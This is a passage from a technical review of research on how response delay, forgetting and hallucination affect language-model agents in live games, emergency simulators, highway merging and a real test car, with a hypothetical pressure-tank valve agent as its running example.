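Occasional slow answers may explain part of the loss in performance. MiMo made half of its Mario decisions within 0.88 seconds, but the slowest 5 percent took more than 13 seconds. Jev's score in Snake fell by more than half even though 95 percent of its answers took less than 0.44 seconds, well within a tick. A game of Snake needs many moves, and a single late turn can end it. Pan and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the live clock also changed the timing information the models received.

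Bird was the only game in which Jev did no worse live. In Bird, the agent chooses a whole schedule of flaps, which the game carries out while the model works on the next one. Pan and colleagues suggest that this protected the agent from delay. Such schedules suit a course the agent can see in advance, but an agent that commits to several seconds of actions cannot react to anything new during that time.

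### Teaching a fast model between games

Pan and colleagues also looked for a way to use the slow model's better judgment without waiting for it. In their method, GPT-6.1-sol studies recordings of Jev's failed games, returns to saved moments with the game paused, and tries other moves. It then writes short instructions for Jev, has Jev try them in real time, and revises them based on the results. New instructions replace the old ones only if Jev scores higher with them on a separate set of tasks. Jev plays the final test without help from GPT-6.1-sol.

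The instructions for Snake, for example, tell the player to check the next turn as well as the immediate move, and to keep an escape route open instead of chasing food into a dead end. After two rounds, Jev's average score rose from 13.51 to 24.19, with gains in all six games. This was still below the 28.31 Jev scored without any teaching when the games were paused, so the instructions made up for only part of the loss caused by delay.

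Combining the teacher's paused practice with the student's live practice seems to have been essential. After one round, instructions based only on recordings of failures left the average at 13.08. Adding only the teacher's practice gave 14.14, adding only the student's gave 13.07, and adding both gave 19.35. However, the variants received different amounts of practice, and scores based on ten tasks vary a lot. The same instructions for Temple scored 47.04 on one set of tasks and 24.90 on another.

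Other models could use Jev's instructions unchanged. StartLux 4B's average rose from 12.22 to 25.05, although about four fifths of that gain came from Temple. StartLux 27B's average rose from 16.62 to 20.43, but it got worse at Tetris and Temple.

The method requires an environment where the teacher can return to a saved moment and try again. This is possible in a game but not with a real tank, so engineers would need a simulator that behaves like the tank. The instructions also cover only situations that somebody has practised. If something new happens during a live run, the fast model has to handle it without the teacher.

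### Training under a running clock

Schneider and colleagues changed the model itself, using reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, on Snake and on Frogger, in which a frog crosses lanes of traffic. The games advanced every 50 to 400 tokens, at least ten times as fast as in Real-Time Reasoning Gym.

The model was trained on games that kept running while it reasoned. The program inserted each new state of the game into the model's context as soon as it appeared, even in the middle of a chain of reasoning, so that the model could revise its decision. The game advanced one step every 1,600 tokens at first, and faster as training went on.

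The researchers then divided the losses into two kinds. In a logic error, the agent makes a wrong move, such as moving the frog in front of a car it can see. In a real-time error, a car hits the frog while the agent is still reasoning. The table gives results for a version of Frogger that the models had not practised, in which the frog must cross the road and return.

| Training | Won at 400 tokens per step | Won at 50 tokens per step | Real-time errors at 50 | Logic errors at 50 |
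|---|---|---|---|---|
| In paused games | 49.2% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| With a fixed limit on reasoning | 97.2% | 24.2% | 0.0% | 75.8% |
| Under a running clock, with all three components | 94.6% | 69.3% | 19.0% | 11.7% |

At the fastest setting, the model trained in paused games always acted too late, so it never made a wrong move. A fixed limit on reasoning removed the delays but led to wrong moves instead. The full method reduced both kinds of error, apparently because the model learned when it had time to reason.

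AgileThinker did badly in this comparison, earning on average 18 percent of the possible reward on unpractised tasks. This does not necessarily contradict the result of Wen and colleagues, because Schneider and colleagues built AgileThinker from the same small model, which they had trained in paused games, and allowed at most 400 tokens per step. That is a tenth of the tightest budget in the earlier test and gives the planner time to write very little.

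Training requires an environment whose speed the developers control, which rules out the physical world. The skill carried over only partly to new tasks. In Snake, at the fastest setting, the fully trained model earned 85 percent of the reward on tasks like those it had practised and 60 percent on a new one. Schneider and colleagues tested only one small model, and they measured delay in tokens, which leaves out network delays and tool calls.

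### Choosing without writing

Decision models such as Jev save time by generating no text. The model processes the description of the situation and the list of choices once, and returns a probability for each choice. This removes the term *Nτ* from the formula for the action age. A rule can also use the probabilities, for example to call an operator when none of the tank's valve settings has a probability above 90 percent.

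*System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on such choices. On 78,362 questions in areas such as law, computer code and safety, Jev was right 72.6 percent of the time and took about a third of a second per question. GPT-6 Luna, a fast language model, reached 71.2 percent in 1.3 seconds. Claude Opus 5.5 did best at 81.1 percent, but took 2.3 seconds and cost about 200 times as much as Jev.

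Models can make a single correct decision more easily than they can complete a whole task. Chen and colleagues also took single steps from recordings of agents at work and asked models for the right decision. Jev, the decision model Decision-2.0-Vega-27B and the language model Qwen3.5-9B all scored 67.8 percent. When the same models had to carry out whole tasks, Jev succeeded in 17.4 percent of runs, Decision-2.0-Vega-27B in 26.5 percent and Qwen3.5-9B in 5.7 percent. Chen and colleagues suggest that errors may build up over a task.

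An ordinary language model can work in the same way if a program reads the probability the model gives each answer and stops the model before it writes anything. Gemma-4-31B took 0.06 seconds when run this way on the researchers' own hardware, and it completed 32.9 percent of the tasks, more than any decision model. But it was overconfident, giving its chosen answer a probability of at least 99.9 percent on 87 percent of the questions, although it was right on only 73.9 percent of them. A rule that calls an operator when the model is unsure would hardly ever have called one.

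Only 14 of the 138 environments keep running while the model computes, so most of these tasks don't measure the effect of delay. The 14 include simple Atari games and simulations of driving and of a drone. Jev succeeded in 7 of 10 runs at a roundabout and 3 of 10 at an intersection, but in none of the highway, merging or drone runs. Even these environments advance by each model's median latency at every decision, so the results don't reflect the effect of a model's occasional slow answers.

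The drawback of this speed is that a decision model cannot propose an action missing from its list or work through a plan in writing, so a person or another program must do that work. In *System1-Arena*, a separate program turned search terms, tool commands and software patches into lists of candidates. The tank's valve settings already form such a list, but the possible repairs for a jammed valve would be much harder to list.

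### From game clocks to real deadlines

A live score depends on the speed of the game as well as on the model. The snake in RealtimeBench moves 1.5 times a second, a speed the designers chose. If it moved once a minute, more than 95 percent of GPT-6.1-sol's answers would arrive within one move, and its paused score would probably be the better guide to its performance. Each of the six games has its own pace, and Temple runs at 30 to 70 percent of its original speed. The finding that delay can reverse the ranking of two models is well supported, but the gap between 1.51 and 13.51 applies only to these games at these speeds.

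The measured latencies carry over to other tasks more easily than the scores do. If GPT-6.1-sol were the valve agent and took as long to answer as it did in Snake, its median answer would come after 14 seconds, within the 25 seconds available. But one answer in twenty would take 35 seconds or more, too late to keep the tank from bursting. Jev would answer in time, but we can't tell from game scores whether it would choose the right setting.

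The games also make some things easier than they would be at work. In RealtimeBench, the agents received accurate text descriptions that could include calculated values, such as the time until the runner in Temple hits an obstacle. An agent that has to interpret a camera image first would be slower and make more mistakes. RealtimeBench also leaves out the delay caused by messages between teammates, which is present in ROAR, a benchmark based on a multi-agent shooter game. Tests with simulated fires and floods come closer to real emergencies.

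Progress scores are a particularly poor measure of safety-critical work. Jev's score of 24.19 is an average of distances, points and lines cleared, each divided by a target the researchers chose, so it does not mean that Jev completed a quarter of its tasks. A later failure never lowers the score, so an agent that kept the tank at a safe pressure for an hour and then let it burst would keep its points for the hour.

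## How the three failures feed one another, and what each remedy costs

At the tank, one failure can set off the others. Suppose the line about the jammed valve has dropped out of the valve agent's context window. The agent reports that the valve works, and the log agent saves this report in the shared notes. The next morning the valve agent retrieves the note and relies on it. To prevent such errors, the engineers lengthen the history, add a checker and have the agents confirm each reading with each other. Every answer now takes longer, so the pressure has changed more by the time the valve moves. If the engineers then shorten the agents' reasoning to reduce the delay, the agents make more mistakes and may write poorer notes.

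Some of these links have stronger evidence than others. In the table, "measured" means researchers changed the cause and recorded the effect. "Inferred" means something else changed along with the cause, and "untested" means only reasoning supports the link.

| Link | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting produces false beliefs | Inferred | A written belief state helped the bomb-disposal team, but it did more than preserve facts |
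| Agents store false beliefs and rely on them later | Measured in separate parts | Memory systems in *HaluMem* saved false details, and models in the addition task made more errors when their record contained errors |
| Delay makes true observations stale | Measured | Clicks on a moving balloon missed when the screen did not wait |
| Haste cuts off reasoning | Measured | DeepSeek-R1 scored about 0.01 when Wen and colleagues stopped it early |
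| Longer histories, checks and messages add delay | Measured, except for history on its own | Running time grows with the number of tokens a model writes, and each check or message means more writing |
| Hasty notes cause forgetting later | Untested | Shorter reasoning can shorten notes, but the effect of those notes is unknown |

### The same valve error from two causes

A remedy for one failure can worsen another, so engineers need to know which failure they have. Suppose the gauge agent correctly reads 7.8 bar, which is within the permitted range, while the pressure rises by 0.1 bar a second. Its message and the valve agent's reply take 20 seconds in total. The valve agent leaves the valve closed, but by then the pressure is 9.8 bar.

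Now suppose the pressure has been 9.8 bar all along, and the gauge agent invents the figure of 7.8 without reading the gauge. The valve agent receives the same message and makes the same wrong decision.

A checker that compares the message with the gauge's record for noon would catch the invented reading, because the record shows 9.8 bar, but it would approve the stale reading, because the gauge did show 7.8 bar at noon. If the checker is a language model that takes 10 seconds, the pressure in the stale case reaches 10.8 bar before the valve agent's decision takes effect.

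Faster agents would help with the stale reading but would only pass on the invented one sooner. A rule that rejects old messages could also accept the invented reading, since it can carry a recent timestamp. A program could catch either error by reading the gauge again just before the decision takes effect. This takes a fraction of a second but works only for facts that a sensor can supply.

### A shooting game that does not wait

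In *ROAR*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how delay affects teams of agents in a three-dimensional shooting game. In its cooperative level, four characters have five minutes to collect coins while gun turrets fire at them. A separate agent controls each character. It receives a picture of what the character sees and text with details such as the positions of coins and turrets, and it answers with a command to move, turn, shoot or jump.

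In the turn-based version, the game waits for all four agents before each step. In the live version, it advances every 250 milliseconds, roughly a person's reaction time, or every 40 milliseconds, a common rate for robots. A command lasts for one step, and if no new command arrives by the next step, the agent does nothing by default. The agents could not message one another, and the researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning.

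The table shows the average cooperative score over 20 games. The score runs from 0 to 1 and depends mostly on the share of coins collected.

| Agent | Median latency | Turn-based | 250 ms steps | 40 ms steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.24 s | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.86 s | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.46 s | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 0.30 s | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
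| Qwen-3.5 27B | 0.21 s | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Qwen-3.5 9B | 0.10 s | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rule-based bot | almost 0 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Gemini was by far the best player when the game waited. When the game ran in real time, it fell behind Qwen-3.5 27B, a smaller model that the researchers ran on their own hardware, and well behind a simple bot that follows rules they wrote. The bot uses the same text and the targets within its character's view, and it has to turn and aim with the same commands as the models.

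In the levels where agents fight one another, some models seemed to benefit from delay. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 0.18 in the turn-based version to 0.21 in both live versions, while Gemini's fell from 0.82 to 0.54 at 40 milliseconds. Wang and colleagues think the weaker models gained because their opponents had got worse. A score from a contest between agents therefore cannot be used to measure how well an agent copes with live play.

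### Old information or standing still

Delay harmed these agents because their commands were based on old information and their characters did nothing between commands. With a median latency of 3.2 seconds, Gemini could give about 93 commands in a five-minute game. Its character acted in about one step out of 13 when steps lasted 250 milliseconds, and one out of 81 when steps lasted 40 milliseconds. The information behind each command was about equally old in both settings, so inactivity probably caused the further fall from 0.13 to 0.04.

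Doing nothing was also a dangerous default. A turret has to turn towards a character before it fires, and it may never fire if the character keeps moving. Turrets that locked onto Gemini's character hit it 31 percent of the time in the turn-based game and 89 percent of the time with 40-millisecond steps. An agent that chose commands at random was hit 85 percent of the time. Continuing to walk by default might have prevented some of those hits, but the researchers tested no other default.

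To vary only the delay, Wang and colleagues held back Qwen-3.5 27B's answers by up to three seconds, in steps of 250 milliseconds. The middle columns of the table cover all four levels of the game, including one with a single character.

| Added delay | Median latency | Steps with a new command | Shots that hit | Cooperative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 s | 74% | 27% | 0.18 |
| 0.25 s | 0.46 s | 49% | 25% | 0.15 |
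| 1 s | 1.21 s | 20% | 14% | 0.09 |
| 3 s | 3.21 s | 8% | 7% | 0.02 |

This is strong evidence that delay itself lowers the score, because the model stayed the same. It does not separate the effect of old information from the effect of inactivity. With three seconds of added delay, the number of new commands fell by 89 percent and the number of coins collected fell by 99 percent. Coins might have fallen by more than commands because some commands were outdated, or because the character stopped before reaching a coin.

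Delay does not explain every result either. Qwen-3.5 9B had a new command ready in 95 percent of the 250-millisecond steps, yet its cooperative score fell from 0.06 to zero.

### Better decisions that arrive later

A single model that controls the whole team can avoid sending two characters after the same coin. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving one model the observations of all four characters and having it choose all four actions. The longer input and output raised Gemini's median latency from 3.2 to 4.9 seconds. The slowest tenth of answers took more than 6.6 seconds, up from 4.0.

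Central control improved cooperation in the turn-based game, which waited for the agents to act. Gemini kept only a small part of this advantage when steps lasted 250 milliseconds. With 40-millisecond steps, central control helped little or not at all and sometimes did worse than separate agents. Qwen-3.5 9B's score rose only from 0.06 to 0.07 even in the turn-based game, while its latency nearly doubled.

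The researchers also gave each agent a memory of earlier observations and actions, with regular summaries, and let it reason in several rounds before acting. This raised Gemini's median latency to 5.9 seconds. With these additions, Gemini's score was much higher in the turn-based game, only slightly higher with 250-millisecond steps, and lower with 40-millisecond steps.

Qwen-3.5 9B benefited more, with its score rising from 0.06 to 0.13 in the turn-based game and from zero to 0.05 with 250-millisecond steps. The additions also roughly doubled its latency, from 0.10 to 0.19 seconds, but that is still less than one step. The same remedy can therefore work for a fast model but take too long for a slow one. The experiment added memory and reasoning together, so how much of the gain or the delay came from memory is unknown.

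More detailed observations also added delay. When Gemini also received the distance to each point in the picture and a list of sounds, its latency rose from 3.0 to 3.8 seconds. Its cooperative score rose from 0.78 to 0.85 in the turn-based game, but only from 0.13 to 0.14 with 250-millisecond steps.

These experiments used pictures as well as text, which limits what they show about agents that only read. In one comparison, Gemini received text alone and answered in half the time, 1.5 seconds. But its cooperative score was only 0.23 in the turn-based game, and it still fell by about two thirds, to 0.08, with 250-millisecond steps. The sample text that Wang and colleagues published lists coins and turrets but no obstacles, so a text-only agent could know where a coin was without knowing what stood in the way.

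Training can improve decisions with little added delay. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-4 E4B, the smallest model in the study, on the single-player level. Its score rose from 0.06 to 0.17 in the turn-based game. On the live clock, its score rose from zero to 0.14 with 250-millisecond steps and from zero to 0.08 with 40-millisecond steps. Its latency hardly changed. The trained model still played poorly, and the researchers tested it only on the level it was trained on.

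### When a slower agent is worth the wait

A simple formula shows when better decisions are worth a longer delay. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is right for the situation the agent observed, *L* the latency in seconds, and λ the average number of relevant changes per second. If changes come at random and any one of them makes the answer worthless, the value of the answer is

$$V = p\,e^{-\lambda L}$$

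The second factor is the chance that nothing relevant changes while the model computes. Suppose, with invented accuracies, that a plain agent is right 70 percent of the time and answers in 3.2 seconds, while an agent with memory and extra reasoning is right 90 percent of the time and needs 5.9 seconds. The slower agent is better only if the average time between relevant changes satisfies

$$\frac{1}{\lambda} > \frac{5.9 - 3.2}{\ln(0.90/0.70)} \approx 10.7 \text{ seconds}$$

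If something relevant changes every 30 seconds on average, the slower agent's answers are worth 0.74 and the faster agent's 0.63. If it changes every 5 seconds, they are worth 0.28 and 0.37. Small gains in accuracy are harder to justify. If the same extra 2.7 seconds raised accuracy from 90 to 95 percent, the delay would be worthwhile only when changes came more than 50 seconds apart on average.

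The shooting game's delay experiment allows a rough check of the formula. Qwen-3.5 27B scored 0.21 in the cooperative level when the game waited. We can fit the formula to the delayed scores by starting from 0.21 and setting the time between relevant changes to 1.4 seconds, a figure that also includes the effect of standing still. The formula then gives 0.18, 0.15, 0.09 and 0.02 for the four delays, exactly the scores in the table. It does not fit the single-player scores well, because they fell quickly at first and more slowly afterwards.

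It also overestimates the harm from the delay that Gemini's memory and extra reasoning add. Gemini's fall from 0.78 to 0.13 would correspond to a relevant change every 1.8 seconds. At that rate, another 2.6 seconds of latency should have cut the value of each answer by more than three quarters. Even raising the 0.78 to the maximum score of 1 could not have made up for that loss. Yet with 250-millisecond steps, Gemini did slightly better with the additions. Perhaps memory helped it choose actions that stayed useful for longer, such as walking towards a distant coin.

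The formula only partly fits the tank. If the pressure rises steadily, there is a hard deadline, and the agent that needs 5.9 seconds is better than the one that needs 3.2, provided both leave enough time for the valve to open. The formula also gives a late answer a value of zero, but opening the relief valve on a stale reading can be worse than doing nothing.

Wang and colleagues also ran two older tests on the same live clock, one about building in the game Minecraft and one about cooking, and gave Gemini only pictures. With 40-millisecond steps, its success rate fell from 45 to 40 percent in building, a difference that one run in 20 could account for, and stayed at 55 percent in cooking. In the shooting game, the same delay of about three seconds cut its success rate from 70 to 5 percent.

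### The price of talking

Central control adds delay when it replaces agents that never talk to one another, as in the shooting game, but it saves time when it replaces a long discussion. *Communication-Efficient Digital-Twin Coordination for Heterogeneous LLM Embodied Agents over Computing Power Networks* (2026) timed several ways of coordinating a team of agents that control physical or simulated bodies. With eight agents, two systems based on dialogue took 8.1 and 13.4 seconds per decision, while one central language model took 0.55 seconds.

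In that study, extra rounds of talk increased the amount of communication fivefold but raised the success rate by only 44 percent. The study's own method, which needs a single round, took 13 to 18 milliseconds and had a success rate similar to the others. Discussion may be unnecessary when agents only have to divide up known tasks, but these results do not show that such a short exchange could settle a disagreement about the facts.

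Removing messages altogether causes other problems. In *MECoBench* (2026), a test of agents in simulated environments, agents that could not communicate generally got in one another's way more often when they shared a workspace. The harm was greater when one agent had to hand something to another in a different area, because many handovers failed. Central control generally improved the division of labour. At the tank, the valve agent needs the gauge agent's messages, but a message with only a number and a time would be quicker to write.

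Slow answers also disrupt conversations with people. In a pilot for *DigitalCoach* (2026), a language model watched two people's screens and told them how to use software. Gemini 3.1 Pro took 6.5 seconds per turn on average, and its instructions often referred to something the person had already moved past. Gemini 3 Flash took 2.4 seconds. Over a typical session of 61 turns, the slower model would add about four minutes of waiting compared with the faster one. Two people are too few to show how often the delay leads to errors, but the pilot is one of the few tests in which the changing environment was a real person at work.

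### The price of checking

*The Cost of Knowing*, an anonymous manuscript under review for a 2026 conference, measured hallucination and running time in the same runs. Pairs of agents competed to summarize about 800 news articles. After each summary, an agent could move on or, if the summary was weak, have another part of the system revise it. A separate program scored each summary from 0 to 1 on how well it agreed with its article. The agents ran on models that are now old, such as GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.

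Revision raised the agreement score by 2.3 to 5.5 percent, depending on the model. In one contest, about a third of one GPT-4o mini agent's model calls (791 of 2,417) were revisions, and the agent took 11 seconds per article in total. In a smaller contest over about 100 articles, one agent made 68 revisions and its opponent made 63. The first agent took 17 percent longer and scored 0.9080, compared with its opponent's 0.9068. The two agents worked through the articles in opposite orders, so the extra revisions may not explain the whole difference in time.

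The winner was the agent with the best overall result after a penalty for calls, tokens, revisions and time. The weight of this penalty is 0.01 in the manuscript, but the published totals fit a weight of 0.1. In the first contest, the agent with the lower agreement score won because it had used fewer resources, but its more accurate opponent would have won with a weight of 0.01. Any single score for accuracy and speed depends on such a weight, and engineers have to choose it for their own task, because a wrong valve setting does far more harm than a wrong summary of a news article.

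The articles did not change while the agents worked, so taking longer did not make a summary less accurate. The study therefore measures how much time checking takes, but not the errors that the delay would cause in a changing environment. The results for summaries also may not apply to actions, because an agent revising a summary can always consult the article.

### The price of thinking less

If checks and messages take too long, developers can save time by reducing the model's reasoning. Wen et al. and Schneider et al. found that this led to bad moves in games. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) tests teams of agents that send one another messages and keep notes in a memory. It adds evidence that reducing reasoning also changes what agents write down.

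With its reasoning set to low, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote notes averaging 69 characters instead of 207. The share of multi-line notes fell from 71.5 percent to 2.1 percent, and turn-by-turn plans almost vanished. Its messages shrank from about three sentences to one and a half. The team's coordination score fell by 7.8 percentage points.

Gemma, a smaller model, responded differently when the researchers switched off its reasoning. It seemed to do some of that reasoning in its notes and messages instead, and its coordination score fell by only 3.3 points. This does not prove that longer notes limited the drop, because the two models differ in many ways and the researchers changed their reasoning by different amounts.

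On a long task, a team could lose more from hurried agents' shorter notes than from their immediate choices. A hurried agent controlling a valve might choose the right setting but fail to note that the valve had stuck. The mistake would appear only hours later, when the original record of the sticking had dropped out of the context window. An engineer looking for the cause would find a memory failure, although it began with a lack of time. No experiment here tracks how notes written in a hurry affect later decisions. A researcher could test this by giving some agents the hurried notes and others the longer notes, letting both groups reason fully, and comparing their decisions.

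### Three factors that nobody here has varied together

None of these studies varies memory, checks against hallucination and the speed of the clock in a single text-based team. The shooting game had a live clock and a version with added memory, but its agents exchanged no messages, and the researchers did not count hallucinated actions. The summary contest measured hallucination and time, but nothing changed while the agents worked. The bomb-disposal game had memory limits and messages, but it did not advance until the agents answered.

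Without such an experiment, nobody can add up the separate effects. Suppose that better memory prevents one error in ten at the tank, a checker prevents another one in ten, and each adds five seconds. Together they might prevent fewer than two in ten, because they would catch some of the same errors, but they would still add ten seconds unless they can run at the same time.

A suitable experiment would run the same team with short and long memory, with and without a checker, and at several clock speeds. For every wrong action, it would have to record whether the agent had invented a fact, forgotten one, or relied on one that had become false since the agent read it. Counting failures alone would not distinguish the two valve errors, because in both the valve stays closed while the pressure is too high.

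## Evidence from tasks with seconds to decide

An agent responding to a fire or oncoming traffic may have only seconds to act, and nobody sets the speed of events as designers do in a live game. Researchers have tested language models on such tasks, mostly in simulators and in a few cases on real machines.

### Fires, floods and storms

HAZARD is a simulator in which an agent rescues objects from a burning room, a flooded room or an outdoor area in a strong wind. It normally stops while the agent decides. Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, removed this advantage by timing each decision and then moving the simulation forward by the same amount. The simulator runs at 30 frames per second, so a decision that takes *t* seconds costs

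$$F = \lceil 30\,t \rceil$$

frames, rounded up. GPT-3.5 took 2.54 seconds per decision, or 77 frames. The agent stood still during those frames while the fire spread, then carried out its choice in a room that had changed. An episode lasted at most 50 seconds for fires and floods and 100 seconds for wind.

Each object started with a value of 5 or 1. A damaged object counted for half its value and a destroyed one for nothing. The value rate is the value rescued divided by the total value at the start. The table gives averages over the three hazards, with 25 test scenes per hazard.

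| Agent | Latency | Actions per episode | Value rate, paused | Value rate, clock running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.00 s | 26 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.54 s | 11 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 4.00 s | 9 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Tree search, no language model | 4.30 s | 8 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 5.46 s | 7 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.94 s | 6 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 9.83 s | 5 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
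| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13.05 s | 4 | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.36 s | 4 | 0.32 | 0.03 |

When the simulator waited, all seven language models beat the fixed rules, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, did best. When it did not wait, only GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 still beat the rules. The models that fell below them included Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, both from 2026. Among the language models, GPT-3.5 lost the least, 0.12 on average, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost the most, 0.41. The tree search, a conventional planning method, lost 0.29, so slow planning hurts performance with or without a language model.

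The exact ranking may change, because most of the models ran on remote servers, whose speed varies with network traffic and load, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. An agent that kept moving while it decided might also lose less. The value rate measures damage to property, so it doesn't show whether an agent acted on a hallucination or arrived too late.

### Planning ahead and reviewing in the background

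Zheng and colleagues also built an agent that does not consult a language model before every step. The model writes an ordered list of objects to rescue, and a simple program has the agent walk to each object in turn, pick it up and drop it off. The program keeps comparing the current situation with the situation when the model wrote the list. It computes a score from elapsed time, the agent's movement, changes to the objects and the spread of the hazard, with extra weight for valuable objects. When the score reaches 0.6, the program discards the list and requests a new one from the model.

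While the agent moves, a second language model checks whether the current action is still appropriate. If the model finds the action appropriate, the agent continues it. In one example, a handbag worth 5 points and a hairbrush worth 1 were both about 44 metres away and hotter than 200 °C. The second model classed the agent's current action as inappropriate and selected the handbag as the new target.

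With both parts, the agent reached a value rate of 0.44 on the running clock, compared with 0.25 for ordinary GPT-3.5. With the list alone, it reached 0.40. Adding the reviewer to the fixed rules raised their score from 0.19 to 0.37.

Some of the gain came from training. The reviewer was a GPT-3.5 model that the researchers had trained on 1,000 demonstrations by GPT-5, and they appear to have trained the list-writing model the same way. This training alone raised the ordinary GPT-3.5 agent's score from 0.25 to 0.35, so 0.35 is the fairer comparison for 0.44. The increase from 0.40 to 0.44 may also be partly chance, because the scores of agents with almost no latency changed by up to 0.03 on a single hazard between the paused and running versions.

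The full agent's latency of 0.38 seconds covers only the time it spent waiting, not the background computation, which a robot with one small computer would have to run on that same computer.

### Merging into traffic

Language models can fail at fast tasks even when delay is not a factor. Qu, Chen and Labi (2026, *Jev with Foresight*) tested Jev, the decision model from the live games, in simulated highway merging. Every half second, Jev chose whether to change lane, speed up, slow down or carry on. The simulator waited for each answer, but Jev's car still collided in 26.0 percent of runs when Jev had only a text description of the scene. The description was accurate, so the collisions came from Jev's mistakes in working out what would happen next.

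The researchers then had a program predict where nearby vehicles would be over the next two seconds for each possible action. It turned the predictions into phrases such as "COLLISION within 1.5 s". In one case, a passenger asked to move left while another car was approaching in that lane at 18 metres per second. Without the predictions, Jev changed lane at once and crashed 0.95 seconds later. With them, it waited 1.5 seconds and then moved over safely.

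The table shows the share of runs with a collision. In the runs in the second column, the other cars followed paths recorded on two California freeways but braked if the test car got in their way.

| What Jev received | Simulated traffic | Recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Scene description only | 26.0% | 48.2% |
| Predictions that other cars keep their speed | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Predictions from a trained language model | 2.4% | 2.8% |
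| Predictions copied from the simulator | 2.0% | 0.0% |

Even the crudest predictions prevented most of the collisions. The trained model's main advantage was in stopping on request, because it could predict that the driver behind would brake too. In recorded traffic, the car took 1.8 seconds to stop with the trained model and 3.4 seconds with the crude predictions.

A full decision took about 0.25 seconds. Given the same predictions from the trained model, GPT-6-luna, a reasoning model, collided in only 0.6 percent of runs but needed 2.2 seconds per decision. The test did not count the effect of this delay, during which a car at 18 metres per second travels about 40 metres.

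When Jev used the trained model's predictions, eight of its 12 collisions involved a car trapped near the end of the ramp. By then the program had marked every option as dangerous for several steps, so the car needed to act earlier, but a two-second prediction may be too short to show that. Qu and colleagues did not test a conventional program that chose actions from the same predictions, so it is unclear how much Jev itself contributed to safety. Its contribution to carrying out passengers' requests is clearer, since the car did what they wanted in 93 percent of trials with free-form commands.

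### How much delay steering allows

Systems that steer directly have much less time. *SWIFT* (2026) delayed the commands of a camera-based system in CARLA, a driving simulator, while the car kept its previous steering and speed controls. The system scored 50 out of 100 with a half-second delay, but only 11 with a one-second delay, at which it succeeded on fewer than 1 percent of routes.

Delay can also cause collisions in driving systems that don't use a language model. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) added delay to a conventional driving network. With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, collision rates were between 0 and 25 percent, depending on the configuration. At 200 milliseconds, they were between 83 and 100 percent.

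Jev's 0.25-second delay would be too long for such steering. In the merging test, Jev chose only a lane and a speed, and conventional code handled the steering.

Published latencies can also leave out the slowest part. *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports 48 milliseconds for the fastest version of its model, but this is only the time taken to produce the car's path. It excludes any written reasoning, because the length of that reasoning varies between queries.

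### A real car in a parking lot

*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested four general-purpose models from 2026 on driving a Toyota Corolla around a 127-metre course marked by cones. The models received camera images instead of text descriptions. Each command set a direction, a steering angle, a speed and a duration. The car followed each command until a new one replaced it, and braked by default if the time ran out first.

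A safety driver had to brake in 10 of the 11 attempts. Only GPT-6 Astra reached the finish zone, taking 4 minutes and 44 seconds on its second attempt. A person would need less than a minute.

| Model | Median time to a motion command | Best progress |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.9 s | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.4 s | 6% |
| Grok 4.6 | 12.5 s | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 22.2 s | 45% |

With Astra in control, the car typically travelled about 4 metres between the last picture and the next command. On its successful attempt, Astra asked for speeds of 0.5 to 0.8 metres per second, compared with up to 1.5 on its first attempt, and looked at the road 33 times instead of 13. Driving more slowly reduces the distance the car covers while relying on an old picture. An agent can slow down like this only where it controls the pace, as in an empty parking lot, and not in an emergency such as a fire.

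Misreading the scene stopped more attempts than delay did. Eight attempts ended at the first corner, where models misjudged which side of a line of cones the lane was on. Both problems may have contributed to the end of Claude Fable's best attempt. The model ordered a gentle right turn 20 seconds after its last picture, and the safety driver had to brake because the car was heading for a traffic island.

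Braking by default kept the car from driving on without instructions, but it made turning harder. The steering wheel took 4.0 seconds to complete most of a turn from a standstill and 1.9 seconds when the car was already rolling. After its second attempt, Grok identified the problem and planned to send each new command before the last one ran out, but on the third attempt its commands still arrived after the car had stopped.

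Ramabadran and colleagues ran only one trial per model, which is too few to show how reliably any of these models drives. The attempts within a trial were also not independent, because they shared a conversation.

### A fast controller under a slow planner

Most physical systems avoid these delays by dividing the work. A conventional controller reads the sensors many times a second and adjusts the motors. The language model sets a goal, such as a destination or a safe distance, and changes it occasionally. While the model computes, the controller keeps using the last goal.

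At the tank, a controller could read the gauge ten times a second and move the valve to hold the pressure at a target the valve agent chooses. If the agent took a minute to answer, the controller would still respond to a sudden rise in pressure.

Some systems have more than two speeds. *TypeGo* (Chen, Schott and Zhong, 2026) ran four loops at once on a real four-legged robot. The slowest loop sets which task has priority, the next divides the task into parts, and a third queues the next movements while the robot carries out the current one. The fastest handles reflexes, such as stepping back when something comes within 20 centimetres. A language model translates each reflex from an ordinary sentence into code in advance, so the robot does not need to call the model in an emergency.

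The design halved the delay between steps compared with a planner that the robot consulted before each step. It also cut the wait for the first action by 73 percent compared with planning the whole task first. Handling a reflex added about 50 milliseconds. These early results concern delay and do not show that the robot caused fewer accidents.

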